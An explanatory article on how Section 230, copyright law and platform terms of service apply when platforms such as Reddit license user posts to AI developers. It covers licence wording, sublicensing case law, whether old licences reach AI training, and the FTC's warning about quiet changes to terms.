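# Section 230 and Platforms' Rights in User Content Sold for AI Training

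## What do platforms sell to AI developers, and which laws apply?

A platform is a service that hosts user content, meaning the posts, images, videos and other material its users upload. Examples include Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, and X, formerly Twitter. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. § 230), enacted in 1996, shields platforms from most lawsuits over user content because someone else supplied it.

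Since early 2024, several platforms have also sold AI developers access to user content and permission to use it. Reddit earns somewhat more than $100 million a year from these data licensing deals.

A platform can argue in one case that a post is someone else's speech, and in another that a company that copied the post without paying took something of value from the platform. Whether these positions are consistent depends mostly on Section 230 and copyright law, which seldom overlap. Section 230 governs who is liable for harm a post causes, while copyright governs who owns the post and who may permit others to copy it.

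### What the buyer gets

Most of Reddit has long been on public web pages, where a developer could copy it for free with an automated program. (Copying it this way without the platform's permission is called scraping, and Reddit has sued over it.) A developer that pays Reddit is therefore buying more than the text.

Reddit's two best-known deals are with Google, announced in February 2024, and OpenAI, announced that May. Most of what the public knows about their terms comes from the companies' announcements and Reddit's own policies. Both buyers connect to Reddit's Data API, which lets one company's software request records from another's. A licensee gets each post as a labelled record with its text, time, forum, score from users' votes, and a pointer to the comment it answers, while a scraper has to extract the text from a web page. The votes show which answers readers preferred, and the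 pointers let a developer reconstruct a discussion in order. New posts also arrive as people write them, so a chatbot can answer questions about that morning's events. On an earnings call on 30 July 2026, chief executive Steve Huffman said Reddit's archive held 26 billion posts and comments, a billion of them new since the first quarter (Reddit, 2026).

Platforms also sell permission to use the content. On the same call, Huffman listed four ways developers use Reddit's text: training models, post-training (the later stage that turns a raw model into one that can hold a conversation), grounding (fetching current text while composing an answer and basing the answer on it), and search indexing. For legal purposes, these fall into two groups. A model trained on a post may never reproduce a line of it, whereas grounding and search can show the post, or a close paraphrase, to a new reader under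 the AI developer's brand. Google's announcement covered both training and display.

Reddit's Public Content Policy, published in May 2024, also requires licensees to respect a user's decision to delete a post and forbids them to use posts to identify the people who wrote them. The deletion requirement is effective for a feed or a stored copy, but much less so for a model that has already trained on the post.

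Platforms get more than money from AI developers. Google's deal gave Reddit access to Google's AI models, and OpenAI agreed to become an advertising partner. *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reports that chatbots that draw their answers from Reddit threads give people less reason to visit Reddit. Chief operating officer Jen Wong and other executives now also want those answers to name Reddit as the source and send people to the site, according to the story.

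Other platforms have made similar deals. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, signed with Google and OpenAI in 2024, and Shutterstock, which sells photographs that contributors upload, has licensed images to OpenAI. In February 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that Automattic, which owns Tumblr and WordPress.com, was preparing to sell posts to OpenAI and the image generator Midjourney. X instead supplied posts to xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot and bought X in March 2025.

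### How much money is involved

Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year to license its content. When Reddit filed to go public that month, it reported licensing contracts worth a total of $203 million, with terms of two to three years.

Reddit reports licensing income only as part of "other revenue", which covers everything except advertising, including Reddit Premium subscriptions. The full-year figures below come from the annual report Reddit filed in February (Reddit, 2026). The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from the July call, and the third-quarter figures come from *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m* (Rijo, 2026).

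| Period | Other revenue | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15.2 million | $804 million | 1.9% |
| 2024 | $114.7 million | $1,300 million | 8.8% |
| 2025 | $140.0 million | $2,203 million | 6.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $43 million | $805 million | 5.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $48 million | $895 million | 5.4% |

The jump between 2023 and 2024 came from the new licensing deals. If the rest of the line stayed near its 2023 level, licensing brought in about $100 million in 2024 and about $125 million in 2025. This estimate should be roughly right, because Reddit's contracts imply the same order of magnitude. At the end of 2025, Reddit had $143.7 million still to recognise as revenue under contracts of more than a year, mostly for content licensing. It expected to recognise $118.9 million of that in 2026 and $24.8 million in 2027.

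The drop in 2027 means that the current contracts are running out. At the 2026 rate, $24.8 million covers about two and a half months, which fits both the three-year terms that began in January 2024 and an analyst's remark on the July call that the renewals fall early in the first quarter. Whether Reddit will renew is less clear. On 22 July 2026, International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) relayed reports that Reddit would let the Google agreement lapse. Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* said only that Reddit might give up the money to stop Google from turning its discussions into answers that people read without leaving Google. This milder version is safer, because when an analyst asked Huffman eight days after the first report whether he could imagine Reddit licensing nothing to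 Google and OpenAI the following year, he replied that "the range of outcomes is wide". He also said the market for Reddit's data was expanding and had more buyers than those two.

Reddit announced no new data licensing deal with its July results, and its shares fell 21% the next day, their worst single-day fall since the company went public. The Straits Times attributed the fall to the lack of new deals, while one analyst on the earnings call blamed stalling user numbers. Both probably contributed. The fall was large given that data licensing supplies about a twentieth of Reddit's revenue.

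Reddit has been closing the free routes to its posts, which it has an obvious interest in doing because it sells access to them. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reported that Reddit planned to retire its RSS feeds, which are machine-readable lists of new posts, in November 2026 and to end access to its old public data API in March 2027, while keeping existing agreements. Vargas's *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (2026) reported that Reddit also planned to test a mode that shows posts only to logged-in users, partly to keep AI companies from scraping them.

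### Section 230 and its three-part test

The word "publisher" in Section 230 comes from defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation. A newspaper that prints a reader's defamatory letter is liable much as if it had written the letter, while a bookshop that sells a defamatory book is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what was in it. In 1995 a New York court, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, treated an online service as a publisher because it moderated its bulletin boards. The ruling gave such services a reason to stop moderating, and Congress responded by passing Section 230 in 1996.

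Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating any "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" provided over the internet. Because of the words "in part", a post can have two providers, the user and the platform.

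Courts break subsection (c)(1) into three parts. The usual wording comes from *Barnes v. Yahoo!*, a 2009 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and therefore many of the big platforms. The shield applies if all three of these are true: the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, the plaintiff's claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from another information content provider. A defendant that fails on one part loses the shield but not necessarily the case, because the plaintiff still has to prove the claim itself, such as defamation.

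The first part is rarely in dispute, since practically any website qualifies. *Barnes* illustrates the second. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had put up fake Yahoo profiles of her with nude photographs, and Yahoo left them up for months. The court dismissed her claim that Yahoo was negligent in failing to remove them, because deciding whether to remove material is what a publisher does. But a Yahoo executive had also promised her that the company would take the profiles down, and the court let her pursue a claim on that promise. Both claims involved the same profiles and the same injury, but the second rested on a duty to keep a promise, which applies whether or not the person who made it publishes anything.

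The third part depends on who created or developed the information. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a flat-sharing site required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then matched people on the answers. The plaintiffs argued that this broke housing discrimination law. The Ninth Circuit denied Section 230 protection for the compulsory questions and the matching, but granted it for a blank box in which users could write anything. The case established the material contribution test, under which a platform has helped to develop content, and so counts as a provider of it, only if it contributed to what makes the content unlawful. Hosting a post or correcting its spelling is not enough.

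The most relevant exception to Section 230 here is subsection (e)(2), under which the statute does not "limit or expand any law pertaining to intellectual property". Section 230 therefore does not protect platforms from copyright claims, though the separate DMCA safe harbour may if they meet its conditions. Courts disagree about how broad the exception is. The Ninth Circuit limits it to federal intellectual property law, while the Third Circuit held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that it also covers a state right of publicity, the right to control commercial use of one's name or likeness.

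### Who owns a post

Under US law, the author of a post owns the copyright in it from the moment of writing. The post must be original, which is a low bar, and exist in some lasting form, as text on a server does. The author need not register the post, add a notice or use a real name to own the copyright. However, the owner of an American work must generally register it before suing for infringement.

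Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not the facts. In the leading case, *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a rival had copied a telephone company's directory, and the Supreme Court held that the effort of collecting facts does not create a copyright in them. This weakens any claim that a platform owns what its users know because it has paid for servers and moderators for years. Copyright doesn't protect names, titles or short phrases either, so nobody owns remarks like "same here" or "try restarting it", which must make up a large share of the 26 billion items on Reddit. Longer posts belong to the people who wrote them, and some posts contain material that belongs to someone else, such as a pasted news article or another person's photograph.

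A copyright owner can license a work exclusively or non-exclusively. An exclusive licence transfers one or more of the owner's rights, and even the owner can no longer use them. Copyright law treats it as a transfer of ownership, requires it to be in writing and signed by the owner, and lets the licensee sue infringers. A non-exclusive licence only gives permission to use the work. The owner keeps ownership and can give anyone else the same permission, and the licensee gets no right to stop others from copying. A non-exclusive licence needs no signature and can arise from conduct.

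Under their terms of service, platforms normally get a non-exclusive licence to users' posts, with the right to grant sublicences that pass this permission on to others. In a data licensing deal, an AI developer gets a sublicence and a feed of the data. A platform can't grant more rights than its users gave it. Because the platform's licence is non-exclusive, the user who wrote a post may also license it to the same developer or to a competitor, and the platform has no copyright in the post to enforce against the user or the developer.

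### An example

Suppose Ana hires a builder to repair her roof, then posts 400 words on a platform accusing him, by name, of fraud. Most of the post is accurate, but one sentence falsely says he took a deposit from another family and disappeared. Without asking the neighbour, she adds a photograph of the sagging roof that a neighbour took. The platform hosts the post and, a year later, licenses its whole archive, including Ana's post, to an AI developer.

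The builder objects to the false sentence, the neighbour objects to the use of the photograph, and Ana objects that the platform sold her writing without giving her a share of the price.

The builder can sue Ana because she wrote the sentence, and Section 230 does not protect her. If he sues the platform for hosting it, he will almost certainly lose, because the platform runs an interactive computer service, his defamation claim treats it as a publisher, and the sentence came entirely from Ana. Section 230 does not block the neighbour's claim, because it is a copyright claim and subsection (e)(2) excludes those. Ana owns the copyright in her 400 words but not in the facts they report, and she has no rights in the photograph. Her licence to the platform can therefore cover the text but not the photograph, whatever terms she accepted when she opened her account.

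## What rights do the terms of service give the platform?

Suppose Ana posted her complaint about the builder on Reddit. By using the site, she accepted its User Agreement, and section 5 sets out what she keeps and what Reddit gets. The wording below comes from the version that took effect on 16 September 2024, which Reddit filed with California's attorney general. Reddit issued a newer version in July 2026, so the current wording may differ.

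### Ownership stays with the user

Under section 5 of Reddit's terms of service, users "retain any ownership rights" they have in their content and grant Reddit a licence to use it. Reddit therefore doesn't own what its users write, though people often say it does. The word "any" matters because users have no ownership rights in some posts, such as very short remarks.

Without that sentence Ana would still own her post, because the rest of section 5 describes only a licence.

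The mistaken belief that Reddit owns its users' posts may come from section 11 of its terms, which lists the site's "compilation, information, data" and computer code as belonging to Reddit or its "third-party licensors". But that section covers only what Reddit provides, and a user who has licensed a post to Reddit is herself a licensor. Reddit owns its software and design, and perhaps a thin copyright in how it selects and arranges posts.

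Because Reddit's licence is non-exclusive, Ana can still sell her account of the roof to a magazine. If the magazine copied it without asking, she could sue for infringement and Reddit couldn't.

A platform's terms could claim ownership of user content instead of a licence to it. In *Metropolitan Regional Information Systems v. American Home Realty Network* (2013), estate agents had clicked a button to accept terms that made every photograph they uploaded to a property-listing database the operator's property. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states, held that a click could serve as the signed document that copyright law requires to transfer ownership. Reddit could therefore try to take ownership of posts in the same way. It has little reason to, because a non-exclusive licence already lets it use and resell them, and it would have to tell millions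 of people that they could no longer republish their own writing.

### The licence, word by word

The licence in section 5 is "worldwide, royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, non-exclusive, transferable, and sublicensable".

The licence is "worldwide" because copyright is national. Ana has separate copyrights in the United States and Germany, for example, and a licence can cover some countries but not others. The word lets Reddit show her post to a reader in Berlin and lets a developer copy it in an Irish data centre. Without it, Reddit would have to argue that anyone who posts on a global site means to license the post globally. It would probably win, but a buyer of 26 billion items would rather not depend on that argument.

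"Royalty-free" means that Reddit owes Ana nothing, however often it uses the post. The term doesn't limit what Reddit may charge other companies. Without it, Ana could argue that the parties had left the price open and that a court should set a reasonable one, although nearly everyone who posts on Reddit expects no payment. Reddit can still choose to pay users. It runs a Contributor Program with separate terms, and section 5 lets it declare any post ineligible for monetisation.

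"Perpetual" means the licence has no end date, and "irrevocable" means the user can't cancel it. Without "perpetual", a court would have to decide how long the permission lasts, and in many states either side can end a contract that has no fixed term. Without "irrevocable", Ana could try to withdraw her permission, and Reddit would reply that she had received the use of the site in exchange. Closing her account doesn't end the licence, because section 17 keeps section 5 in force afterwards. Under copyright law, an author may end a licence after 35 years, whatever the contract says. Reddit's oldest posts date from 2005, so nobody could use this rule against Reddit before 2040.

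Reddit's requirement that licensees respect deletions protects users more than the licence does, but it comes from the Public Content Policy, which Reddit can rewrite.

"Transferable" lets Reddit transfer the licence to another company, such as one that buys its business. By default, the holder of a non-exclusive copyright licence needs the copyright owner's consent to do this, so without this term, a buyer of the site might have no clear permission to display two decades of posts.

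"Sublicensable" lets Reddit keep the licence and give others permission under it. By default, a licensee can't pass its permission on unless the owner has agreed. Without this word, Reddit could still sell Google a fast, well-labelled feed, but not permission to copy its contents. Google would have to ask each author or rely on fair use, the doctrine that excuses some copying without permission.

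The licence then lists permitted acts, which follow the rights that copyright law reserves to an author: copying, adapting, distributing, performing and displaying. Copying matters most for training because a developer has to copy a post to put it in a dataset. Showing the post in a search result also requires the right to display it. The right to "prepare derivative works" covers new works based on the old one, such as translations and abridgements. Without it, Reddit could show Ana's post as she wrote it, but a machine translation, close summary or chatbot's paraphrase would be open to challenge. Some authors have argued in court that a trained model is a derivative work of its training text. If a court agreed, the licence would cover the model as well.

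The licence also covers any name, username, voice or likeness that comes with the post. This matters because copyright permission alone would not satisfy the right of publicity.

Users also agree that Reddit may strip metadata from their posts, and they waive any claim to attribution. A developer can therefore use Ana's text without her username. Federal law forbids removing, without permission, information that identifies a work's author, so Ana's consent closes off a claim she might otherwise have had. Reddit's executives, however, now want chatbots to credit Reddit.

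### The sentence about AI training

In 2024, Reddit added a sentence to section 5 of its terms under which the licence includes the right to use posts "to train AI and machine learning models". The sentence opens with "For example", and Reddit described it to California as an example of the licence's scope. On that view, the sentence gave Reddit no new rights. Whether it covers posts written before 2024 depends on what earlier versions of the terms allowed.

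Without the sentence, Reddit would still have a decent argument, but a weaker one. The words "copy" and "sublicensable" are broad enough to cover training. However, the sentence just before it, on supplying posts to companies that "partner with Reddit", lists only "syndication, broadcast, distribution, or publication", and training a model is none of these in any ordinary sense. A user could argue that she expected her post to appear on other websites but never agreed to its use in training software.

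The added sentence deals with this but leaves a small gap: it doesn't specify who does the training. To cover training by OpenAI or Google, Reddit has to combine it with the word "sublicensable". This seems sound, since a licensee with the right to sublicense can normally let others do what it may do itself.

### How far a sublicence reaches

The most useful rulings on platforms' power to sublicense come from photographers' lawsuits in one federal trial court, the Southern District of New York. Other courts don't have to follow them, and none of the cases involved a bulk sale to an AI developer.

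In January 2010 Daniel Morel, a photographer in Haiti, uploaded pictures of the earthquake to TwitPic, a service for sharing images on Twitter. Another user copied them and posted them as his own. The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) distributed them, and the Washington Post published some. AFP argued that Twitter's terms gave it permission to use the pictures. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, quotes part of Twitter's licence. The licence was worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free and sublicensable, much like Reddit's.

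Judge William Pauley rejected the argument at an early stage of *AFP v. Morel*. He read the terms as allowing sublicences "only to Twitter and its partners", and AFP was not a partner (IP In Brief, 2011). TwitPic's terms covered only TwitPic and its affiliated sites. AFP then claimed to be a third-party beneficiary, an outsider whom the parties to a contract intended to benefit. Judge Alison Nathan, who had taken over the case, rejected that claim too. In January 2013 she ruled that AFP and the Post had infringed Morel's copyrights (Lawrence and Kitano, *Thinking About Using Pictures Pulled From Twitter?*, 2013). A jury later awarded Morel about $1.2 million.

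An AI developer that scrapes Reddit can't use the licence Ana gave Reddit as a defence. Google is in a stronger position because it has a contract with Reddit and seems to be the kind of partner Pauley had in mind.

In the Instagram cases, the company using the content had dealt with the platform only through its general rules. In *Sinclair v. Ziff Davis*, the news site Mashable offered the photojournalist Stephanie Sinclair $50 to use a photograph. She refused, and Mashable embedded her public Instagram post instead. (Embedding means putting code in a web page that makes the reader's browser fetch the post from Instagram, so the publisher never stores a copy.) Judge Kimba Wood dismissed Sinclair's claim in April 2020, reasoning that Sinclair had given Instagram a sublicensable licence and that Instagram had used it to let websites embed public posts.

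Seven weeks later, another judge in the same court, Katherine Polk Failla, ruled in *McGucken v. Newsweek*, a case about an Instagram photograph by Elliot McGucken that Newsweek had embedded. She accepted that Instagram could have sublicensed the picture but found no evidence, at that stage of the case, that it had. Within days, Instagram told the news site Ars Technica that it granted no sublicence for embedded posts. Wood then revived Sinclair's claim after deciding that Instagram's policies were too unclear to support a dismissal.

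A platform's power to sublicense gives a third party no rights until the platform uses it. A signed data licensing deal is much better proof that it has done so than a webpage of developer policies. A buyer still has to check that the contract covers its use of the content and that Reddit received the right to that use from the user.

### What the user takes on

Reddit's terms make Ana responsible for the neighbour's photograph, which she had no right to license. Under section 5 she warrants, or guarantees by contract, that she has every right needed to grant the licence. She broke that warranty when she uploaded the picture. The warranty gives Reddit a claim against her, but it doesn't give Reddit the neighbour's permission.

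Under the indemnity in section 12, Ana must cover Reddit's losses, including its lawyers' fees, from third-party claims connected with her content, to the extent the law allows. Read literally, this would cover a suit by the neighbour over Reddit's sale of the photograph, even though Reddit kept the money. Ana might persuade a court that this goes too far. The indemnity also protects Reddit's affiliates, contractors, service providers and licensors, but the list doesn't mention licensees, so an AI developer would seem to have no claim against her under the indemnity.

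An indemnity from millions of pseudonymous users isn't worth much in practice, because Reddit would have to find Ana, sue her and collect the money. The indemnity is more likely to affect bargaining, since a user who threatens to sue Reddit over a post could face a claim in return.

Ana's liability under the indemnity has no cap, while section 13 limits Reddit's total liability to her to the greater of $100 and what she paid Reddit in the previous six months. Section 13 also excludes lost profits, which is roughly what a user seeking a share of a data licensing deal would be claiming.

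Reddit also disclaims responsibility for what users post, and section 5 of its terms makes the author alone responsible. But a contract binds only those who accept it. If the builder has never used Reddit, he hasn't agreed to these terms, and Section 230 rather than the terms blocks his defamation suit against the company.

Section 7 of the agreement also forbids users and visitors from collecting data from the site except as Reddit permits. Reddit allows programs to crawl the site, or visit its pages automatically, if they obey its robots.txt file, which is a public list of instructions for such programs. Scraping requires Reddit's written consent. These restrictions are promises by users and visitors, and they do not give Reddit ownership of the posts. It is harder to say how well Reddit can enforce them against a company that never agreed to them.

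Section 3 goes further and forbids users to sell, distribute or commercially exploit "Content" without Reddit's written agreement. The definition of "Content" includes users' own posts. Read literally, section 3 would stop Ana from selling her own 400 words to a magazine, which is inconsistent with a non-exclusive licence under which she keeps ownership. A court would most likely apply section 5 instead, because it deals specifically with what users submit. The careless drafting may be another reason why people think Reddit owns their posts.

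### How other platforms' terms compare

Users keep ownership of their content on every platform in the table, and no platform promises to pay them for AI training. The platforms differ in their opt-outs and in what happens after a user deletes content.

| Platform and date of terms | Who keeps title | Does the platform name training by other companies? | Opt-out | Payment promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
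| Reddit, 2024 | User | Names training, and separately allows supply to partners | None in the agreement | None |
| X, 2026 terms and 2024 privacy policy | User | Yes, in the privacy policy | Yes | None |
| Meta, 2025 | User | Not in the licence clause | None in the licence clause | None |
| LinkedIn, 2025 | User | Yes, for companies in the Microsoft group | Yes, but training is on by default | None |
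| YouTube, current setting | User | Yes | Off unless the user turns it on | None |
| Stack Overflow, Creative Commons licence | User | No, but the licence lets anyone reuse posts on conditions | None | None |
| Tumblr and WordPress.com, 2024 setting | User | Yes | Yes, for each blog | None |

X's licence is the most explicit about payment. *Content License Including AI Training*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reproduces the clause from the version dated 9 October 2026. Users let X use their content "for any purpose", including to train its models, and agree that access to X is sufficient payment. X may also make posts available to other companies, whether or not they are partners. The clause omits "perpetual", "irrevocable" and "transferable", which gives users slightly more room to dispute the licence than they have on Reddit. As on Reddit, users keep their rights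 in what they post, according to ConductAtlas' *User Retention of Content Ownership*.

The opt-out is in X's privacy policy, not its terms of service. Fortune (2024) reported that the policy from November 2024 lets companies that receive user data train their own AI models on it unless the user opts out, but didn't make clear how to do so. A user who opts out has still granted the licence, so the setting protects her only as long as X honours it. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) lists no change to the content licence among the October revisions, but it does list a waiver of jury trials where the law permits one, in addition to X's existing waiver of class actions. The class action waiver makes lawsuits less likely, because few people would sue alone over posts worth a few cents.

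Meta's and LinkedIn's licences to user content can end, unlike Reddit's. According to ConductAtlas, Facebook users grant Meta a sublicensable, transferable and royalty-free licence that must follow their privacy settings and ends when Meta's systems delete the content. A post that Ana shared only with friends would therefore be much harder to license to an outside developer. Meta's users also keep ownership of what they create, according to ConductAtlas.

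Under LinkedIn's agreement of November 2024, which appears in its *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), deleting a post ends LinkedIn's licence to it except where LinkedIn has already sublicensed it to others. For members worried about AI training, that exception could leave deletion with little effect. The same revision dropped an older commitment to get a member's consent before giving others the right to publish her content elsewhere. LinkedIn instead agreed to honour the audience a member chooses for a post, such as connections only. LinkedIn's rules on copying by others are better drafted than Reddit's because they forbid copying without the consent of the content's owner, who is usually the member.

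LinkedIn's current agreement, dated November 2025, still gives the company and its affiliates a sublicensable licence, according to ConductAtlas. Those affiliates include Microsoft, LinkedIn's owner. LinkedIn widened its data sharing across Microsoft's services that month, according to Sifaoui, Naidu and Schneider in *LinkedIn shares data with Microsoft and its subsidiaries to train AI models* (2025). Windows Latest (2025) found the AI training setting switched on by default, including in the EU and the UK. However, LinkedIn said it wouldn't pass personal information from the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area to affiliates for this purpose without further notice.

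YouTube, by contrast, leaves training by outside companies off until a creator turns it on. YouTube's *Your content & third-party training* explains that creators can allow every company or pick from a list, and can change their choice at any time. YouTube may share a video with a company only if every rights holder has allowed that company. If Ana had filmed the roof and used someone else's music, her consent alone wouldn't be enough. Reddit handles the same problem with a warranty, which is cheaper to run but leaves unlicensed material in its archive. YouTube's setting doesn't restrict its owner, Google. YouTube doesn't arrange payments, and it warns creators that it can't control what a company does with their videos.

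When Automattic prepared to sell Tumblr and WordPress.com posts in February 2024, it gave each blog a setting to prevent sharing with third parties, including AI companies. Bloggers had to turn the setting on themselves.

Stack Overflow's contributors publish under a Creative Commons public licence, which for posts since 2018 is CC BY-SA 4.0. It lets anyone copy and adapt an answer, even commercially, if they credit the author and release any adaptation under the same licence. An AI developer that met these conditions could therefore use the answers without Stack Overflow's permission. Whether training triggers the conditions is unsettled, because the licence doesn't impose them on uses that copyright law already allows, such as fair use.

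Stack Overflow receives answers under the same licence as the public, which would require the company to credit authors too. But when it signed with OpenAI in 2024, its terms also gave it a direct right to use answers commercially. Contributors can fairly argue that they gave their work to the public on equal terms, though Stack Overflow can reply that they also granted it this additional right.

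## Did people who posted years ago agree to AI training, and can they withdraw?

Reddit added a sentence about AI training to its user agreement in 2024, when the site was nineteen years old. Suppose Ana posted a 600-word guide to fixing a leaking gutter there in 2012. Reddit's user agreement in the early 2010s gave it permission to use and adapt posts in any medium, existing or future, for any purpose, and to authorise others to do the same. Reddit would argue that training a model is a use, so Ana licensed her guide for training the day she posted it.

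Ana would reply that she was only giving the website permission to operate. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote in 2024 that for most of Reddit's history, few users could have imagined AI training. That is surely true, but it doesn't settle whether they agreed to it, because courts look first at what the licence covers and only then, if at all, at what the person granting it had in mind.

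### How courts read an old licence when a new use appears

American judges have faced this problem with each new way of selling old work, and they have not all solved it the same way.

In *Cohen v. Paramount Pictures Corp* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that a 1969 licence to use a song in a film shown in theatres and on television did not cover videocassettes of the film. Herbert Cohen had licensed the song for *Medium Cool* and reserved every right he did not grant. Paramount later acquired the film, sold it on videocassette, and argued that playing a cassette on a television set was exhibition "by means of television". The court disagreed because a broadcaster decides what viewers see and when, while the owner of a cassette can play it at will. Home video recorders did not exist in 1969, so the producer could not have bargained or paid for that market. Because copyright law aims to benefit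 authors, the court was also reluctant to extend a limited licence to a medium unknown when it was granted.

The ruling is narrower than it first looks because Hug distinguished two cases Paramount had cited, in which film studios won the right to sell cassettes under old contracts. Those contracts, unlike Cohen's, expressly covered methods not yet invented.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, gives less weight to what the parties could foresee. In 1939 Igor Stravinsky licensed Disney to record *The Rite of Spring* "in any manner, medium or form" for use in the film that became *Fantasia*. Disney released the film on video in 1991 and reportedly made $190 million, according to *Fantasia* in the film litigation archive FilM Suits. The music publisher Boosey & Hawkes, which had acquired Stravinsky's rights, sued over sales abroad. The music was in the public domain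 in the United States, according to FindLaw's *Second Circuit Reversal Regarding Disney's Fantasia On Videocassettes*. A trial judge ruled for the publisher, but the Second Circuit vacated that ruling in 1998. Judge Pierre Leval refused to favour either authors or licensees. He reasoned that if the words of a licence reasonably cover the new use, the party who wants an exception should have negotiated one.

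Leval built on *Bartsch v. MGM* (1968), in which the same court let a studio put a film on television under a 1930 licence. Judge Henry Friendly thought it hopeless to reconstruct what the parties had intended nearly forty years earlier. But he qualified the rule in a passage quoted in IP in Brief's *Old Wine in New Bottles* (2010), saying it is fair to make the author negotiate the exception at least when the new medium was not "completely unknown" at signing. *Boosey* did not test that limit, because Disney had evidence that a small home-viewing market for films already existed in 1939.

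Leval's neutral rule can still favour authors. Between 1961 and 1982 William Styron, Kurt Vonnegut and Robert B. Parker gave publishers the right to "print, publish and sell" their novels "in book form". In 2001 a start-up, Rosetta Books, bought electronic rights from the same authors and began selling ebooks, and Random House sued. In *Random House, Inc. v. Rosetta Books LLC*, Judge Sidney Stein refused to stop the sales. The contracts had separate clauses for book-club, reprint and Braille editions, which would have been pointless if "book form" meant every kind of book. The authors had also crossed out some of the rights on the printed forms. *Boosey* and *Bartsch* were both about showing a film on a different screen, but Stein considered an ebook a different medium from paper because a reader can search it, annotate it and change its type.

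His decision was preliminary. The Second Circuit upheld it in March 2002 but saw "some appeal" in the argument that an ebook is simply a form of book, according to Publishers Weekly's *Court Denies RH Appeal Against Rosetta* (2002). The companies settled before a trial could decide that question.

### Reading Ana's 2012 licence

On Reddit's wording, Ana would probably lose under either *Boosey* or *Cohen*. Under *Boosey*, "use" and "any purpose" comfortably cover training, and she negotiated no exception. *Cohen* looks more promising for her, because nobody in 2012 was paying for forum posts to build chatbots. But Cohen's licence named two kinds of exhibition and reserved the rest, while Ana's had no such limits and covered future media, much like the contracts that Hug distinguished from Cohen's.

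Twitter users might have a better argument than Reddit users that the old terms did not cover AI training. Twitter's 2012 terms covered any medium or distribution method, existing or future, but lacked Reddit's phrase about any purpose. A clause about future media most naturally concerns where a post may appear, and a model's training set is not an obvious example. However, Twitter's licence did include the words "use" and "process", so the argument is reasonable but not strong.

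Leval's reasoning also fits form contracts less well. Styron could strike out a clause and Stravinsky could ask for one, but a person signing up to a forum can only accept the terms or leave. Under California law, which governs Reddit's agreement, courts interpret unclear language in a form contract against the company that drafted it. This rule helps Ana only if a court finds the language unclear, and "any purpose" is fairly clear.

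Whether training was "completely unknown" in 2012 depends on how one describes it. Engineers were already using text from the web to train spam filters and translation software, but selling an archive of conversations to a company whose product answers questions in place of the forum was a different use. Courts have not settled which description to use, and a judge could defend either.

German law would give Ana more protection. If a contract does not specify the uses it covers, German courts limit the grant to what the contract's purpose required, and a grant of rights for kinds of use unknown at the time generally needs a signed document. A click in 2012 would not normally meet that requirement. Whether German law applies to a given user's contract with an American platform is a separate dispute.

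All of this concerns permission under copyright. If a court finds that training is fair use, the developer needs no copyright licence from anyone, regardless of the wording of the 2012 agreement.

### When new terms bind an existing user

Reddit could avoid the argument about 2012 if Ana had accepted the 2024 terms. The Ninth Circuit held in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022) that a user accepts online terms only if the site gives reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the user does something that unambiguously shows agreement. In that case, two women had filled in forms on web pages that promised rewards and then clicked a large "continue" button. A line in tiny grey type between the form and the button referred to terms that required arbitration. When the women sued over unwanted marketing calls and texts, the court refused to send them to arbitration, because the line was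 too easy to miss and nothing told them that clicking meant agreeing.

Changes to a contract also require notice. Talk America took over Joe Douglas's long-distance telephone service and posted a revised contract on its website with new charges, an arbitration clause and a class-action waiver. Douglas paid automatically by credit card, had no reason to visit the site, and used the service for four years without knowing about the changes. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that the new contract was only an offer, which he could not accept without having seen it. Customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes.

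Continued use can therefore amount to consent only if the user had notice of the new terms, and the company must be able to prove that notice. In *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), the same court applied delivery drivers' 2016 terms instead of the 2019 terms Amazon said it had emailed them, because Amazon had not shown that the email gave adequate notice.

Reddit's agreement treats anyone who keeps using the site after new terms take effect as having accepted them, and leaves it to Reddit whether to send an email. That is probably enough to bind someone who posts daily and has clicked through a banner about the change. Someone who left in 2015 has not accepted the new terms, so her posts remain under whatever version she last accepted. It is harder to say which licence covers the older posts of a user who has notice of the 2024 terms and keeps posting. Under Section 5, users grant the licence when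 they create or submit content, which suggests that the new sentence applies to new posts and leaves the gutter guide under its old licence. Reddit would say that the sentence only explains what the old licence always allowed, which brings the dispute back to *Cohen* and *Boosey*.

### The FTC's warning and its inquiry into Reddit

Whether new terms bind a user is a question of contract law, but a company can also face penalties under consumer protection law for how it introduced them. In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned on its technology blog that a company may act unfairly or deceptively if it starts sharing people's data with others, or using it for AI training, and tells them only through "a surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy.

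The agency cited two of its own cases. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, with changing its privacy policy so that it could share customers' data without telling them or asking for consent. In 2023 it brought a similar charge against a genetic testing company that had changed its policy to allow sharing data it already held with a wider range of outside companies. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *FTC guidelines on using consumer data for new AI projects* (2024) drew a stricter rule from the post, that a material change affecting data already collected requires affirmative consent, not just notice. VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* called the warning late, since Google, for one, had already changed its policy in July 2023.

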